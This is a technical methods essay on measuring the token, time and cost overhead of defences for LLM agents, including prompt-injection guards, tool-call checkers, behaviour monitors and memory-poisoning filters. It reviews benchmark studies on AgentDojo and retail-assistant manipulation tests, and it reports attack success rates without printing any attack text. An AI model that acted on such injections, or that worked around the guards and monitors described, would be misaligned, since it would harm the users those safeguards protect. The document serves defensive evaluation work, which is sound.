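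$$O(d,t_0)+\bigl[A(t_d)-A(t_0)\bigr]+\bigl[O(d,t_d)-O(d,t_0)\bigr].$$

In the nine-turn case, the three parts are 3,600, 16,500 and 1,800 tokens. The guard used the 1,800 tokens to check the three extra turns. If own cost is measured on the undefended trace, it is 3,600 tokens and behavioural cost is 18,300. If it is measured on the defended trajectory, own cost is 5,400 and behavioural cost is 16,500. Both pairs are correct and add up to 21,900, but mixing them in one table would be a mistake.

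Dividing by the number of turns doesn't remove the dependence on run length. The undefended agent averages 3,250 tokens per turn. The guarded agent averages 3,100 because it stops at turn three, before the later turns that use more tokens, so the guard seems to save tokens. Some guards also use more tokens per turn in longer runs. A guard that reads the agent's whole context plus 100 tokens of instructions averages 2,600 tokens per turn over three turns, 3,350 over six and 4,100 over nine.

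Averages over many tasks can completely hide the tokens a defence itself adds. Suppose the 600-token guard stops 26% of runs at turn three and adds 3,600 tokens to each of the others without changing them in any other way. The savings on the stopped runs nearly cancel the added tokens, so the average difference in live-run totals is only 12 tokens.

### The trajectory as a mediator

The changed trajectory is an effect of the defence, not a confounder. A confounder influences both whether a run has the defence and what the run costs. For example, if a company turns on a guard only for risky tasks, and risky tasks take longer anyway, then comparing its guarded and unguarded runs will wrongly count that extra time as part of the guard's cost.

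In an experiment, the researcher decides which runs have the defence, so the task can't influence that choice. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this kind of design on AgentDojo in *TraceGrant*. They gave every defence the same tasks, starting states, tools and execution limits, ran each case three times, and reset the simulated applications before each run. Their own defence, TraceGrant, writes a contract from the user's request that lists the permitted actions and required steps. It checks each action against the contract and accepts the task as finished only after verifying the required steps. If the agent declares success too early and has to keep working, the defence has caused the extra turns. The trajectory is then a mediator, which means that the defence changes it and it in turn changes the cost.

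An end-to-end difference from such an experiment is a valid estimate of the defence's total effect on cost, subject to noise between repeated runs. It needs no correction for the changed trajectory, because the total effect includes that change. For the same reason, it does not isolate the defence's own cost.

Epidemiologists had to separate these quantities long before there were LLM agents. Judea Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), discusses a drug that gives some patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The natural direct effect of the drug is the change in the outcome if patients took it but kept to the aspirin they would have taken without it. The natural indirect effect is the change if they went without the drug but took the aspirin that it would have led them to take. James Robins and Sander Greenland, in *Identifiability and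 Exchangeability for Direct and Indirect Effects* (1992), had called these the pure effects and defined a "total" version of each. With the defence as the drug and the trajectory as the aspirin, the terms translate like this:

| Effect | For an agent | Nine-turn example |
|---|---|---|
| Natural or pure direct | O(d, t₀) | 3,600 |
| Total direct | O(d, t_d) | 5,400 |
| Natural or pure indirect | A(t_d) − A(t₀) | 16,500 |
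| Total indirect | A(t_d) − A(t₀) + O(d, t_d) − O(d, t₀) | 18,300 |
| Total | A(t_d) − A(t₀) + O(d, t_d) | 21,900 |

The total effect equals the pure direct effect plus the total indirect effect, or the total direct effect plus the pure indirect effect. Adding the two pure effects gives 20,100 tokens in this example, which leaves out the 1,800 tokens that the guard used on the extra turns.

Pearl also defines a controlled direct effect, in which the researcher sets the mediator to a chosen value instead of the value it would have had without treatment. Replaying a trace from another source, such as a different model or a public collection, measures this effect. The result is O(d, m) for that trace m, and it equals the natural direct effect only if m is what the undefended agent would have done on the tasks in question.

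Robins and Greenland showed that assigning the treatment at random is not enough to separate direct from indirect effects without further assumptions, even if every patient gets both treatments in turn. No patient is observed taking the drug while using aspirin as they would have without it. Software makes this easier, because a researcher can store a tool result and give it to a guard again. Liao and colleagues did something similar to measure security, building 82 forbidden actions from valid recorded runs and submitting them straight to TraceGrant's enforcement step, so the result didn't depend on whether the model would have proposed them. TraceGrant rejected all 82. A cost measurement can hold the agent's behaviour fixed in the same way, except where the defence would have ended or redirected the run before the recorded events took place.

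Robins and Greenland warned that adjusting for a mediator can introduce bias even in a randomised experiment. The number of turns is a mediator here, so the common shortcut of comparing only runs with the same number of turns, or including that number in a regression, can bias the result. Among nine-turn runs, for example, the unguarded ones may be hard tasks with long documents, while many of the guarded ones may be easy tasks that false alarms prolonged. The comparison would then underestimate the guard's overhead because the guarded tasks are easier on average.

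### What a deployer pays

A company that wants to predict its bill with the guard turned on has a good case for ignoring the decomposition. It pays for retries, extra turns and repeated tool calls, whatever caused them, and it keeps any savings. If the test used the company's own model, agent program and mix of tasks, the number it needs is the end-to-end difference, not the 3,600 tokens from a fixed trace.

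Published tests rarely match a company's own conditions, and the behavioural part of an end-to-end difference is sensitive to them. Even within a single benchmark, the difference can change direction. Shi and colleagues found that, with the attack present, Progent raised the average time of a Banking task from 3.8 to 8.7 seconds but lowered that of a Travel task from 15.7 to 12.6. Checking tool calls can't save time in itself, so the agent probably did less work in the Travel runs, unless the model provider happened to respond faster.

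The share of attacked runs matters even more. Liao and colleagues ran 949 attacked cases and 97 benign ones for each defence, so 91% of their runs contained an attack. Suppose the example agent takes nine turns instead of six whenever it obeys an injection, and the 600-token guard prevents this and changes nothing else. The guard then saves 12,900 tokens on each run where the agent would have obeyed and adds 3,600 to every other run. Li and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 30.7% for undefended GPT-4o-mini. At that rate, the agent would obey in about 28% of all runs in this mix, and the guard would lower average token use by about 1,000 per run. If a deployed agent would obey an injection in one run out of 1,000, the same guard would raise the average by almost 3,600 tokens, or 18%.

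The guard breaks even when the agent would obey in 22% of runs. Few deployments are likely to come near that, so tests made up mostly of attacks can greatly understate how many tokens a defence would add in use. The guard's rate of 600 tokens per turn carries over to other conditions, and a company can apply it to its own traces. But the company needs live runs on its own tasks to find out how often the guard would change its agent's behaviour.

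### Counting only completed tasks

Leaving out failed runs or dividing the total by the number of successes does not measure the cost of a defence. Researchers may want to do one or the other because a defence can lower the total by abandoning tasks. Suppose the undefended agent completes 100 tasks in six turns each. The guard leaves 60 of these runs unchanged, stops 25 at turn three, and adds three turns to the other 15, which the agent still completes.

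| Calculation | No guard | Guard | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all runs | 19,500 | 22,395 | +15% |
| Average over completed runs | 19,500 | 26,760 | +37% |
| All tokens divided by completed tasks | 19,500 | 29,860 | +53% |
| Guard run on the undefended traces | 19,500 | 23,100 | +18% |

Averaging over completed runs selects runs by whether they finished, which is determined after the defence has acted. Here it removes all the runs that the guard cut short and keeps all those it prolonged. With real defences the bias can go the other way. When Li and colleagues gave their agent a fixed plan that it could not revise, the share of benign tasks it completed fell from 63.6% to 43.2%, and its success rate dropped sharply on tasks that took three or more steps. An average over completed runs would therefore mainly cover short tasks that use few resources.

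Comparing the agents only on tasks that both completed removes this mismatch, but it also removes the tasks on which the defence had the largest effect. The set of shared tasks also changes with the defence. When Liao and colleagues removed the part of TraceGrant that verifies the results of actions, the share of benign tasks completed fell from 80.7% to 68.4%, so comparing the overheads of even these two versions would use a different set of tasks from the one either version completed. The OSWorld comparison has a one-sided version of this problem, because Foerster and colleagues picked tasks that the undefended agent had solved, which left out any that only the defended agent could solve.

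Dividing all tokens by the number of successes gives the average token use per finished task. This is useful to someone who discards failures and tries again, provided that another attempt has a fair chance of success. It doesn't if the defence blocks that task every time. The average also combines token use and reliability in one number. With the benign completion rates that Li and colleagues report, DRIFT's ratio to the undefended agent rises from 2.9 to 3.2 and CaMeL's from 7.4 to about 12. CaMeL's token use is the same in both calculations, but its ratio rises because it completed about 38% of the tasks, compared with 64% for the undefended agent.

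Li and colleagues go further with an efficiency score, which subtracts the attack success rate from the share of tasks completed and divides the result by total tokens. The two percentages come from attacked runs and the tokens from benign ones, so the score doesn't describe any actual set of runs. The undefended agent scores 21.4, slightly above DRIFT (20.9), and the tool filter scores far above both (86.6). When attacks succeed more often than the agent completes its tasks, the score is negative and using more tokens improves it. The defence that puts delimiters around tool results scores −0.9 with 0.88 million tokens, and would score about −0.45 with twice as many.

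## How much identical runs differ

An agent given the same task twice rarely takes the same steps. The model picks its tokens partly at random, and one different token can lead to a different tool call, after which the two runs differ in length and cost. A difference between a run with a defence and a run without one therefore includes random variation as well as the defence's effect.

Averaging n runs divides the standard deviation of the random part by √n but leaves the systematic part, including any behavioural cost, unchanged.

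### Monitoring that seemed to save time

Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, ran into this variation when they timed a monitoring system. AgentSpy runs an agent in a small virtual machine and records the system calls and network traffic of every program the agent starts. It blocks nothing and adds nothing to the model's context, so it should not change what the agent does. (A defence that never raises an alarm provides a similar check on noise.)

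The experiment used a fast, a medium and a slow task for each of three models. It also tested a second set of monitoring tools with a fourth model on three attacked tasks. Each task ran ten times with monitoring and ten times without, for a total of 240 runs. The table gives the median time in seconds, plus or minus one standard deviation.

| Model | Task | With monitoring | Without | Change in median | p-value |
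|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Fast | 23.3 ± 6.5 | 26.0 ± 5.3 | −10% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Middling | 147.4 ± 37.4 | 148.1 ± 22.0 | −0.5% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Slow | 768.2 ± 151.1 | 767.3 ± 188.4 | +0.1% | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Fast | 77.7 ± 38.4 | 101.2 ± 51.3 | −23% | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Middling | 185.0 ± 110.6 | 265.3 ± 96.5 | −30% | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Slow | 375.4 ± 79.1 | 429.1 ± 110.0 | −13% | 0.16 |
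| GLM-5.3 Flash | Fast | 68.9 ± 43.9 | 58.7 ± 23.0 | +17% | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Middling | 151.8 ± 74.3 | 184.1 ± 155.8 | −18% | 0.38 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Slow | 998.5 ± 74.3 | 1,021.4 ± 117.0 | −2% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Fast | 84.4 ± 37.2 | 80.8 ± 20.0 | +4% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Middling | 141.2 ± 35.5 | 107.1 ± 43.8 | +32% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Slow | 336.0 ± 50.8 | 360.6 ± 84.1 | −7% | 0.52 |

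The median was lower with monitoring in eight of the 12 comparisons. Monitoring takes processor time and disk space and can't speed an agent up, so Bühler and colleagues attribute these differences to variation between runs. This is plausible, because a split at least as uneven as eight to four would occur 39% of the time if monitoring had no effect. The standard deviations range from 7% to 85% of the median and are typically about 25%.

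The p-values come from a Mann-Whitney U test, which compares two samples by the ranks of their values, and none is near the usual threshold of 0.05. The effect sizes (differences measured in standard deviations) are small in eight comparisons and medium in four. Bühler and colleagues conclude that AgentSpy adds no significant overhead, but note that they could detect only large effects with ten runs per condition. They calculate that detecting the observed differences would take between 30 and 18,200 runs per condition. Those differences are a poor basis for planning a test, because they are probably mostly noise and most are in the opposite direction from what overhead would cause.

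### Repeated runs of coding agents

Token use and spending vary about as much as time. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in public software projects. On average, the most expensive of the four runs used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Expensive tasks also varied more from run to run. The more expensive runs viewed and edited the same files repeatedly far more often, which suggests that much of the variation comes from the path the agent takes.

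The cost ratio between the most and least expensive runs tends to grow with the number of runs, so it is hard to compare between studies. The geometric standard deviation avoids this problem. It is the standard deviation of the logarithm of cost, converted back into a ratio. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran the model Kimi K3 on five SWE-bench Verified tasks, with 12 versions of each task description and three levels of reasoning effort. Each combination ran 15 times, for 2,700 runs. The median geometric standard deviation of cost within a combination was 1.34. If the logarithm of cost is roughly normal, about two-thirds of runs in a combination with that spread cost between 75% and 134% of the typical run, and the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is about 30%.

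The task description barely affected this spread, which ranged from 1.29 to 1.40. The standard deviation in dollars rose almost in proportion to the average cost, which is a good reason to work with ratios.

Bai and colleagues found a twofold range, which implies a similar spread. Four draws from a normal distribution span about 2.06 standard deviations on average, so a twofold range corresponds to a geometric standard deviation of about 1.40.

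*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports a larger spread in cost. The study tested six coding agents with several models on improving a program that predicts flight delays. In the 25 agent-model pairings with complete cost data for three runs, the most expensive run typically cost 2.2 times as much as the cheapest, which corresponds to a geometric standard deviation of roughly 1.6. One agent's three runs cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09 at list prices, and the provider served 74%, 89% and 56% of their input from its cache. Some of the spread in cost may therefore come from the cache rather than the agent.

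### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher runs one task n times with a defence and n times without it. Let s be the standard deviation of log cost within each arm, and let d be the logarithm of the cost ratio to be detected. The difference between the two average log costs then has a standard error of s√(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level needs a difference of 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. To reach that in 80% of experiments, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. So

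$$d=(1.96+0.84)\,s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad n\approx 15.7\,\frac{s^2}{d^2}.$$

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use the same formula with the constant rounded to 16. For a spread of 1.34, s = ln 1.34 = 0.293. For a 5% overhead, d = ln 1.05 = 0.0488, so detecting it takes about 565 runs per arm. The table gives the number of runs per arm for other overheads and for the larger spread.

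| Overhead to detect | Spread of 1.34 | Spread of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 565 | 1,457 |
| 10% | 148 | 382 |
| 20% | 40 | 104 |
| 50% | 8 | 21 |
| 100% | 3 | 7 |

Detecting an overhead half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. At the average prices in Smékal's experiment, the 1,130 runs needed to detect a 5% overhead on a single task would cost about $130 at the lowest reasoning effort and $630 at the highest, excluding any extra cost from the defence. Detecting the overhead of the guard in the earlier example, which adds 3,600 tokens to an otherwise unchanged six-turn run of 19,500, would take about 47 runs per arm.

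Three runs per arm are far too few to measure a moderate overhead on one task. With a spread of 1.34 and a true overhead of 20%, the defended runs would appear to use fewer resources on average than the undefended runs in 22% of such experiments.

The formula assumes that log cost is normally distributed, that runs are independent, and that the spread is known and equal in both arms. For very small samples, it gives slightly too few runs. The figure of 1.34 is a median for one model on coding tasks. A task with twice the value of s needs four times as many runs.

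The ratio in the formula compares geometric mean costs, but a bill depends on the ordinary average. A defence that makes a few runs much longer can raise the two by different amounts. For example, a guard that triples the cost of one run in 20 and leaves the others unchanged raises the ordinary average by 10% but the geometric mean by only 5.6%.

Smékal first stopped every run at 60 turns, which mostly cut off runs with sparse task descriptions because they took longer. With a limit of 120 turns, 108 of the 112 affected runs finished. If a defence makes runs longer, a turn limit can also hide part of its overhead.

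### What pairing by task removes

Most evaluations use many tasks, and token use and cost vary far more between tasks than between repeated runs of the same task. Bai and colleagues found that their most token-intensive tasks used about seven million more tokens on average than their least intensive ones. The median costs of the five tasks in Smékal's experiment ranged from $0.11 to $1.16, with a geometric standard deviation of about 2.6. If each arm of a comparison drew its own random tasks from a collection like this, the comparison would need about 12 times as many runs as one on a single task.

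Pairing avoids this penalty. The researcher runs every task in both arms, takes the difference in log cost for each task and averages the differences. Whatever makes a task expensive in both arms drops out. Two things stay in: the random variation of both runs, and any variation in the defence's effect from task to task. With N tasks and r runs per arm on each, the variance of the average difference is

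$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{2s^2}{r}+v^2\right),$$

where v is the standard deviation of the effect across tasks.

That last term can be large. When Smékal cut the task description to a bare user story, the cost rose on all five tasks, by 13%, 16%, 21%, 24% and 115%. The estimated spread of the effect between tasks was 29%, or v = 0.255. A defence could easily be as uneven, since a guard may never interrupt one task and repeatedly block another. The table shows the smallest overhead that a paired comparison on the 97 benign tasks in AgentDojo would detect 80% of the time, for v = 0 and v = 0.255.

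| Runs per arm on each task | Same effect on every task | Effect varies between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 15% |
| 3 | 7% | 10% |
| 10 | 4% | 8% |

Extra repeats help less in the last column because they reduce only the random variation. To get a more precise estimate there, the researcher needs more tasks, unless they only want the average effect on these 97 tasks.

Pairing also makes the AgentSpy timings more informative. Averaging the 12 changes in median on a log scale gives a 5% reduction in time, with a 95% confidence interval from a 15% reduction to a 6% increase. This estimate is rough because it pools two sets of monitoring tools and gives every task equal weight, but it narrows the range of plausible effects more than the 12 separate tests do. A slowdown of a few percent remains possible, while an average slowdown of 20% looks very unlikely.

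The two published token totals for DRIFT on AgentDojo differ by 46%. By the same arithmetic, with a spread of 1.34, two single passes through the same 97 tasks would typically differ by about 4%, or about 10% if a fifth of the tasks accounted for nearly all the tokens. Random variation therefore probably does not explain the gap, unless token use varies far more between identical runs on AgentDojo than it does for coding agents.

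Pairing by task doesn't protect against changes at the model provider. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two models on consecutive days and acknowledge that the result includes the effect of anything that changed at the provider in between. More repeats on the same two days would not remove that effect, but alternating between the two models would spread it over both.

### Why a shared seed stops helping

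Each run of the same task still has its own random variation, and the difference between two runs includes the variation from both. If the two variations had a correlation of ρ, the term 2s² in the variance would shrink to 2s²(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.9, a comparison on one task would need only a tenth as many runs. People who run computer simulations often get this benefit by starting both versions from the same random seed, so both use the same sequence of random numbers.

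With an agent, a shared seed helps only while the two runs have the same context. Suppose a guard removes a passage from the third tool result. Until then, the model has the same input and the same random numbers in both runs, so it can produce the same tokens. After the removal, the probabilities for the next token change, and the same random number may select a different token. If one output is even one token longer, every later random number is used at a different position. After that, the runs may differ about as much as two runs with different seeds. In the six-turn example, the three identical calls account for only 7,500 of the 19,500 input tokens, so most of the input tokens come after the runs diverge. A defence that adds a warning to the system prompt changes the context before the first output token, so the seed may not help at all.

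Repeated runs on hosted models often don't even start identically. The service that Smékal used accepts a seed but doesn't always return the same output for the same seed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, whose work Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka summarise, found that repeated runs of coding agents diverge within the first few percent of their tokens. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes its most probable token, doesn't reliably prevent this. The agents in *TokenCast* ran at temperature zero wherever the model allowed it, and repeated runs still varied widely. Forcing the model to emit recorded tokens does remove the variation in what it writes.

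## Counting the defence's own tokens in live runs

If a defence makes its own model calls, researchers can count the tokens those calls use in live runs, without replaying anything. They label every call by purpose (the agent's work, the defence or the grading of answers) and add up the tokens under each label. Random variation in the agent's token use then doesn't affect the defence's total, except where it changes how often the defence runs.

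Counting the defence's own tokens can make the estimate much more precise. The earlier 600-token guard, for example, adds 18% to a six-turn run. If the token use of both agent and guard varies between runs with a CV of 30%, then with ten runs per arm, comparing total token use estimates the overhead with a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Dividing the guard's labelled tokens by the undefended agent's average reduces the standard error to about 2.5 points.

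### Four memory defences

Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, used this method on an agent with a long-term memory. The agent reads a conversation one turn at a time, and a model extracts anything worth remembering and stores it. To answer a question later, the agent retrieves the ten most similar memories and adds them to its context. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false text into the store to influence later answers. Bhowmik tested four defences against it but used no attacks, in order to measure what the defences cost in normal use.

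The conversations came from LoCoMo, a public collection of long dialogues with questions about them. Bhowmik used the first 150 turns of each of five conversations, 750 turns in total, with 255 questions. The agent ran three times on each conversation in each of six setups: with no defence, with each of the four defences alone, and with all four together. This made 90 runs. Every model call went through a logging proxy, a program between the experiment and the model providers that labelled the call with its purpose, run and step.

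| Defence | What it checks | Model calls per repeat | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | Each turn, against eight text patterns | 0 | 0% |
| Provenance | Whether each turn came from the user | 0 | 0% |
| Anomaly detection | Each turn, with an LLM | 750 | 1.5% |
| Reranker | Each retrieved memory, with an LLM | 2,550 | 3.0% |
| All four | All of the above | 3,300 | 4.5% |

The overhead of defence d is the number of tokens labelled as defence in its runs, divided by the number labelled as the agent's in the undefended runs:

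$$\tau_d=\frac{T_d^{\text{defence}}}{T_{\text{none}}^{\text{agent}}}.$$

In the notation used earlier, this is O(d, t_d) divided by A(t₀). Bhowmik fixed the denominator at the undefended agent's tokens so that changes in the agent's token use would not affect the percentage. If the denominator were the defended agent's tokens, the 600-token guard's overhead would be 24% when it stops the run at turn three, 18% over six turns and 15% over nine. The run in which the guard used the fewest tokens would have the highest overhead. With the fixed denominator, the figures are 9%, 18% and 28%, in proportion to the tokens the guard used.

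The two defences that make no model calls also never blocked anything, so they show how much results vary by chance. LoCoMo doesn't record where a turn came from, and the provenance check treated every turn as the user's. The agent's accuracy was still nine percentage points higher with this check than without it in one conversation, and 0.8 points higher on average. In the same conversation, the agent stored an average of 268 memories with sanitisation and 247 with no defence, although it received the same turns. Comparing total tokens could have counted the effects of such differences as overhead, whereas the labelled count is correctly zero for both defences.

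Anomaly detection changed the agent's behaviour. It blocked the same three of the 750 turns in every repeat. After it blocked a single turn in one conversation, the agent stored 268 memories instead of 253, and only 31% of its answers matched the undefended agent's word for word. With sanitisation, all of them matched. Bhowmik therefore doesn't treat anomaly detection's 4.7-point accuracy gain as a benefit. The 1.5% overhead doesn't include any effect on the agent's own token use.

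The labels also need to record which model handled each call. In an earlier version of the study, GPT-4o-mini produced both the reranker's verdicts and the defended agent's answers, while the undefended agent answered with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. No call failed, and the reranker appeared to reduce accuracy by 4.4 points. Bhowmik later ran the undefended agent with GPT-4o-mini on the same stored memories and found that the change of model alone reduced accuracy by 2.9 points, which left 1.5 points for the reranker. This split is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals for both parts include zero. With the same model in both arms, accuracy was 0.6 points higher with the reranker, which is also within the noise.

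A model swap would also distort the cost figure. Models divide text into tokens differently and have different prices, so the ratio of defence tokens to agent tokens would mix two units. The current version of the experiment stops if any call reaches the wrong model. It also confirms that each defence gave exactly one verdict on every item it was supposed to check. Otherwise, a guard that often failed to run could appear to use few tokens. The earlier code counted a check as a pass if it still failed after several attempts.

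The overheads of 1.5% and 3.0% depend on the ratio of questions to turns. Anomaly detection runs once per turn, the reranker runs ten times per question, and this test had about one question for every three turns. If each defence kept using as many tokens per call as it did in this test, the two would use about the same number of tokens with one question for every six turns. With one question per turn, the reranker would use about six times as many as anomaly detection.

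The percentages also count input and output tokens equally, although output tokens usually cost more. The two LLM defences reply with one-word verdicts, while the agent writes memories and answers, so the percentage overhead is probably lower in money than in tokens, unless caching discounts more of the agent's input than the defence's.

### Price per check and number of checks

Bhowmik's experiment used conversations that were already written, so no defence could change their length or the number of checks. The overhead of all four defences together is therefore the sum of their separate overheads. But an agent that uses tools chooses its own actions, so a guard can change how many actions there are to check. If one guard blocks a call before a second guard sees it, the second has one fewer check to make.

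The number of tokens a guard uses on a trajectory is the number of checks multiplied by the average number of tokens per check. Reporting the two numbers separately lets readers recalculate the total for runs of a different length.

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides both numbers. StepGuard is a four-billion-parameter model that checks every proposed tool call before the program carries it out. On AgentDojo, each check took 599.9 milliseconds and generated 195.5 tokens, and each task averaged 4.22 checks. That comes to 2.53 seconds and about 825 generated tokens per task. The table applies the same time and token count per check to other numbers of checks.

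| Run | Checks | Guard time | Tokens generated by the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AgentDojo task, as measured | 4.22 | 2.5 s | 825 |
| Example agent, six turns | 5 | 3.0 s | 978 |
| Example agent, nine turns | 8 | 4.8 s | 1,564 |
| Run with 18 tool calls | 18 | 10.8 s | 3,519 |

These figures leave out the tokens that the guard reads, which probably far outnumber those it generates. StepGuard's prompt contains instructions, the user's request, the list of tools, the proposed call and the history of the run. Suppose that everything except the history takes 2,000 tokens and each earlier step adds 500. Five checks then need 15,000 input tokens and eight need 30,000, so 60% more checks double the input. For a guard like this, an average token count per check applies only to runs of similar length. A better estimate uses a fixed number of tokens per check plus a number for each earlier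 step. The time per check may also rise in longer runs, which would make the 10.8 seconds in the last row too low.

Zheng and colleagues also measured an older guard, ShieldAgent-THU, with the same agent. It took 896.3 milliseconds per check and apparently made 5.86 checks per task, for a total of 5.25 seconds per task. StepGuard's time per task is 52% lower, but its time per check is only 33% lower. With StepGuard's 4.22 checks per task, ShieldAgent-THU would have taken 3.78 seconds. So 1.25 seconds of the 2.72-second gap comes from StepGuard's faster checks, and 1.47 seconds comes from its smaller number of checks.

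The extra checks may come from false alarms. When either guard blocks a call, the program prompts the agent to reconsider, and any new call needs another check. In separate tests on labelled examples, ShieldAgent-THU classified only 42% of the safe examples as safe. It also let more attacks through on AgentDojo (18% succeeded, compared with 1% for StepGuard), which may have added calls too. The averages don't show how much false alarms and successful attacks each contributed.

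Zheng and colleagues report that StepGuard accounts for 7.24% of the total time per task. This percentage isn't comparable with Bhowmik's overheads because it is a share of the defended run's time, which includes the guard's own time. Dividing the guard's time by the time for the rest of the run gives 7.8%, which is the overhead relative to the undefended agent only if the guard left the agent's own time unchanged.

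A guard's token count also depends on which calls it checks. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on a simulated retail assistant while a simulated customer tried to talk it into forbidden actions, such as sending a refund as a gift card to a new email address. These guards check only calls that would change something, so they run less often than a guard that checks every call.

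After a block, the guard returns an explanation and a permitted next step, and the conversation continues. The assistant may then propose another call, which the guard must also check. The customer is also an LLM and adapts to the assistant's replies, so a block can change what both of them do next. Two guards on the same assistant and task may therefore check different numbers of calls. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as the assistant, the share of attacks that led to a forbidden action or a wrong final result fell from 47% without a guard to 35% with one guard and 33% with the other, so the guards changed some conversations.

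The two guards also differ sharply in how many tokens they use per check. Tool-Guard applies rules written in code and makes no model calls, so it uses none. (Shi and colleagues tested a different defence with the same name.) Policy-Guard prompts an LLM with the store's policy, the full conversation, earlier tool results, the proposed call and a checklist for that tool. Hashemi Rad and colleagues also tested Policy-Guard without the checklist. Removing it shortens the prompt for each check, but it may also change which calls the guard blocks and therefore how many checks follow, so the total tokens per conversation may not fall.

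### Defences that work harder on some tasks

The average number of tokens per check is less informative when most checks use few tokens and a few use many. In *ExpGuard*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested a defence for agents that save lessons from past runs and reuse them. When the agent retrieves a lesson, a small trained model estimates the risk that it would help an attacker or make the task fail. If the risk is high, an LLM rewrites the lesson and the small model scores it again, with further rewrites if necessary. The table gives averages per task, plus or minus one standard deviation.

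| Defence | Seconds added | Defence tokens |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.69 ± 0.14 | 0 |
| OWASP Agent Memory Guard | 1.71 ± 0.40 | 0 |
| A-MemGuard | 13.24 ± 3.83 | 2,471 ± 654 |
| LLM that audits and rewrites lessons | 24.34 ± 8.53 | 4,067 ± 1,275 |
| ExpGuard | 9.69 ± 8.44 | 1,598 ± 1,547 |

ExpGuard's token use has a coefficient of variation of 97%, compared with 26% for A-MemGuard. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rewrites cause this variation, but say they would need logs of individual tasks to confirm it. If they are right, the average of 1,598 tokens depends heavily on how many risky lessons the tests contained, and a company whose agent rarely retrieves one would use fewer tokens. To estimate its own use, the company would need the average number of tokens per rewrite and the number of rewrites, and a single total per task gives neither.

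The token column counts only the LLM tokens the defence uses while the agent is working, so PIGuard, a small classifier, has a count of zero. The column also excludes the preparation of ExpGuard's training data. For each training example, Chen and colleagues ran the agent from the same saved point with the original lesson and again with a neutralised version. Three such pairs per example gave the best results in their tests, which means six agent runs for each example. This is a one-off cost, like fine-tuning a model, so it adds less to the cost per task the more often the company uses the defence.

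The defence-token column also excludes the agent's own tokens. In one set of attacked runs, the agent completed 33% of tasks with no defence and 70% with ExpGuard. A change that large probably altered the length of many runs, but the column doesn't show whether the agent used more or fewer tokens.

### What the labels miss

A label on a model call covers the whole call, so it can't separate text that the defence added to the agent's prompt from the rest. It also can't show which of the agent's calls the defence caused. The table gives the results of Bhowmik's formula for several defences on the example agent, which uses 19,500 input tokens over six turns without a defence.

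| What happens | Agent's tokens | Defence's tokens | Labelled overhead | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 600-token guard leaves the run at six turns | 19,500 | 3,600 | 18% | +18% |
| The same guard causes three extra turns | 36,000 | 5,400 | 28% | +112% |
| A guard with coded rules causes one extra turn | 24,500 | 0 | 0% | +26% |
| The program repeats a 50-token request after every tool call | 20,250 | 0 | 0% | +4% |
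| A 1,500-token call selects tools and removes 1,000 tokens of descriptions | 13,500 | 1,500 | 8% | −23% |

The labelled overhead equals the change in the total only in the first row, where the guard makes separate calls and doesn't change the agent's behaviour. In the last row, the overhead is positive even though the defence reduces the total.

Repeating the user's request would always have a labelled overhead of zero, even in Li and colleagues' AgentDojo runs, where it increased total token use several-fold.

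Researchers can count the tokens in the added text if they keep more detailed records. The program that inserts the text can record its length and count how many later calls include it. If a guard blocks a call in turn two of a six-turn run and adds a 100-token explanation to the history, the calls in the four remaining turns each include those 100 tokens. The program can move these 400 tokens from the agent's total to the defence's.

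Extra or missing turns are harder to attribute to the defence. The log records the agent's total tokens for every run, so subtracting the undefended average from the defended one estimates how much the defence changes the agent's own token use. But this again compares live runs, so it includes the random variation that the labels kept out of the defence's own total. Under the assumptions at the start of this section, ten runs per arm would give this estimate a standard error of about 13 percentage points, even if the guard had no effect on the agent.

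Some designs don't divide neatly into agent and defence. CaMeL's planner both does the agent's work and protects the run. It accounted for most of CaMeL's overhead in the OSWorld tests, so the measured overhead would be very different depending on whether the planner was counted as part of the defence or the agent. AgentSentry has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because one of its tests can reuse the agent's next action. Anyone publishing an overhead for such a system needs to state which calls they counted as the defence's.

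Labels also don't make two guards' totals comparable. Each total comes from a trajectory that the guard helped to create, as with the 4.22 and 5.86 checks per task on AgentDojo. Dividing by the number of checks removes the difference in count, but the calls may still differ. One guard may have checked mostly short calls early in a run, and the other longer calls that came after several blocks. To compare their token use on the same calls, both guards must be given the same recorded list.

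## Replaying recorded tool calls through a defence

In the simplest form of fixed-trace replay, a program reads a stored run and, without running the agent's model, presents each tool call and result to the defence as if an agent had just produced it.

### The procedure

1. Run the undefended agent on a set of tasks and record each run.
2. Store every tool call, its arguments and its result in their original order. Also store anything else the defence reads, such as the user's request, the list of tools, earlier approvals and the time of each event.
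3. Before each replay, return the defence's memory and any files it reads to their starting state.
4. Feed the events one at a time to each defence and to an empty baseline, which is the same replay program with a defence that does nothing.
5. Log each decision and the tokens and time it took. If the defence blocks a call, log the block and carry on with the next recorded event.
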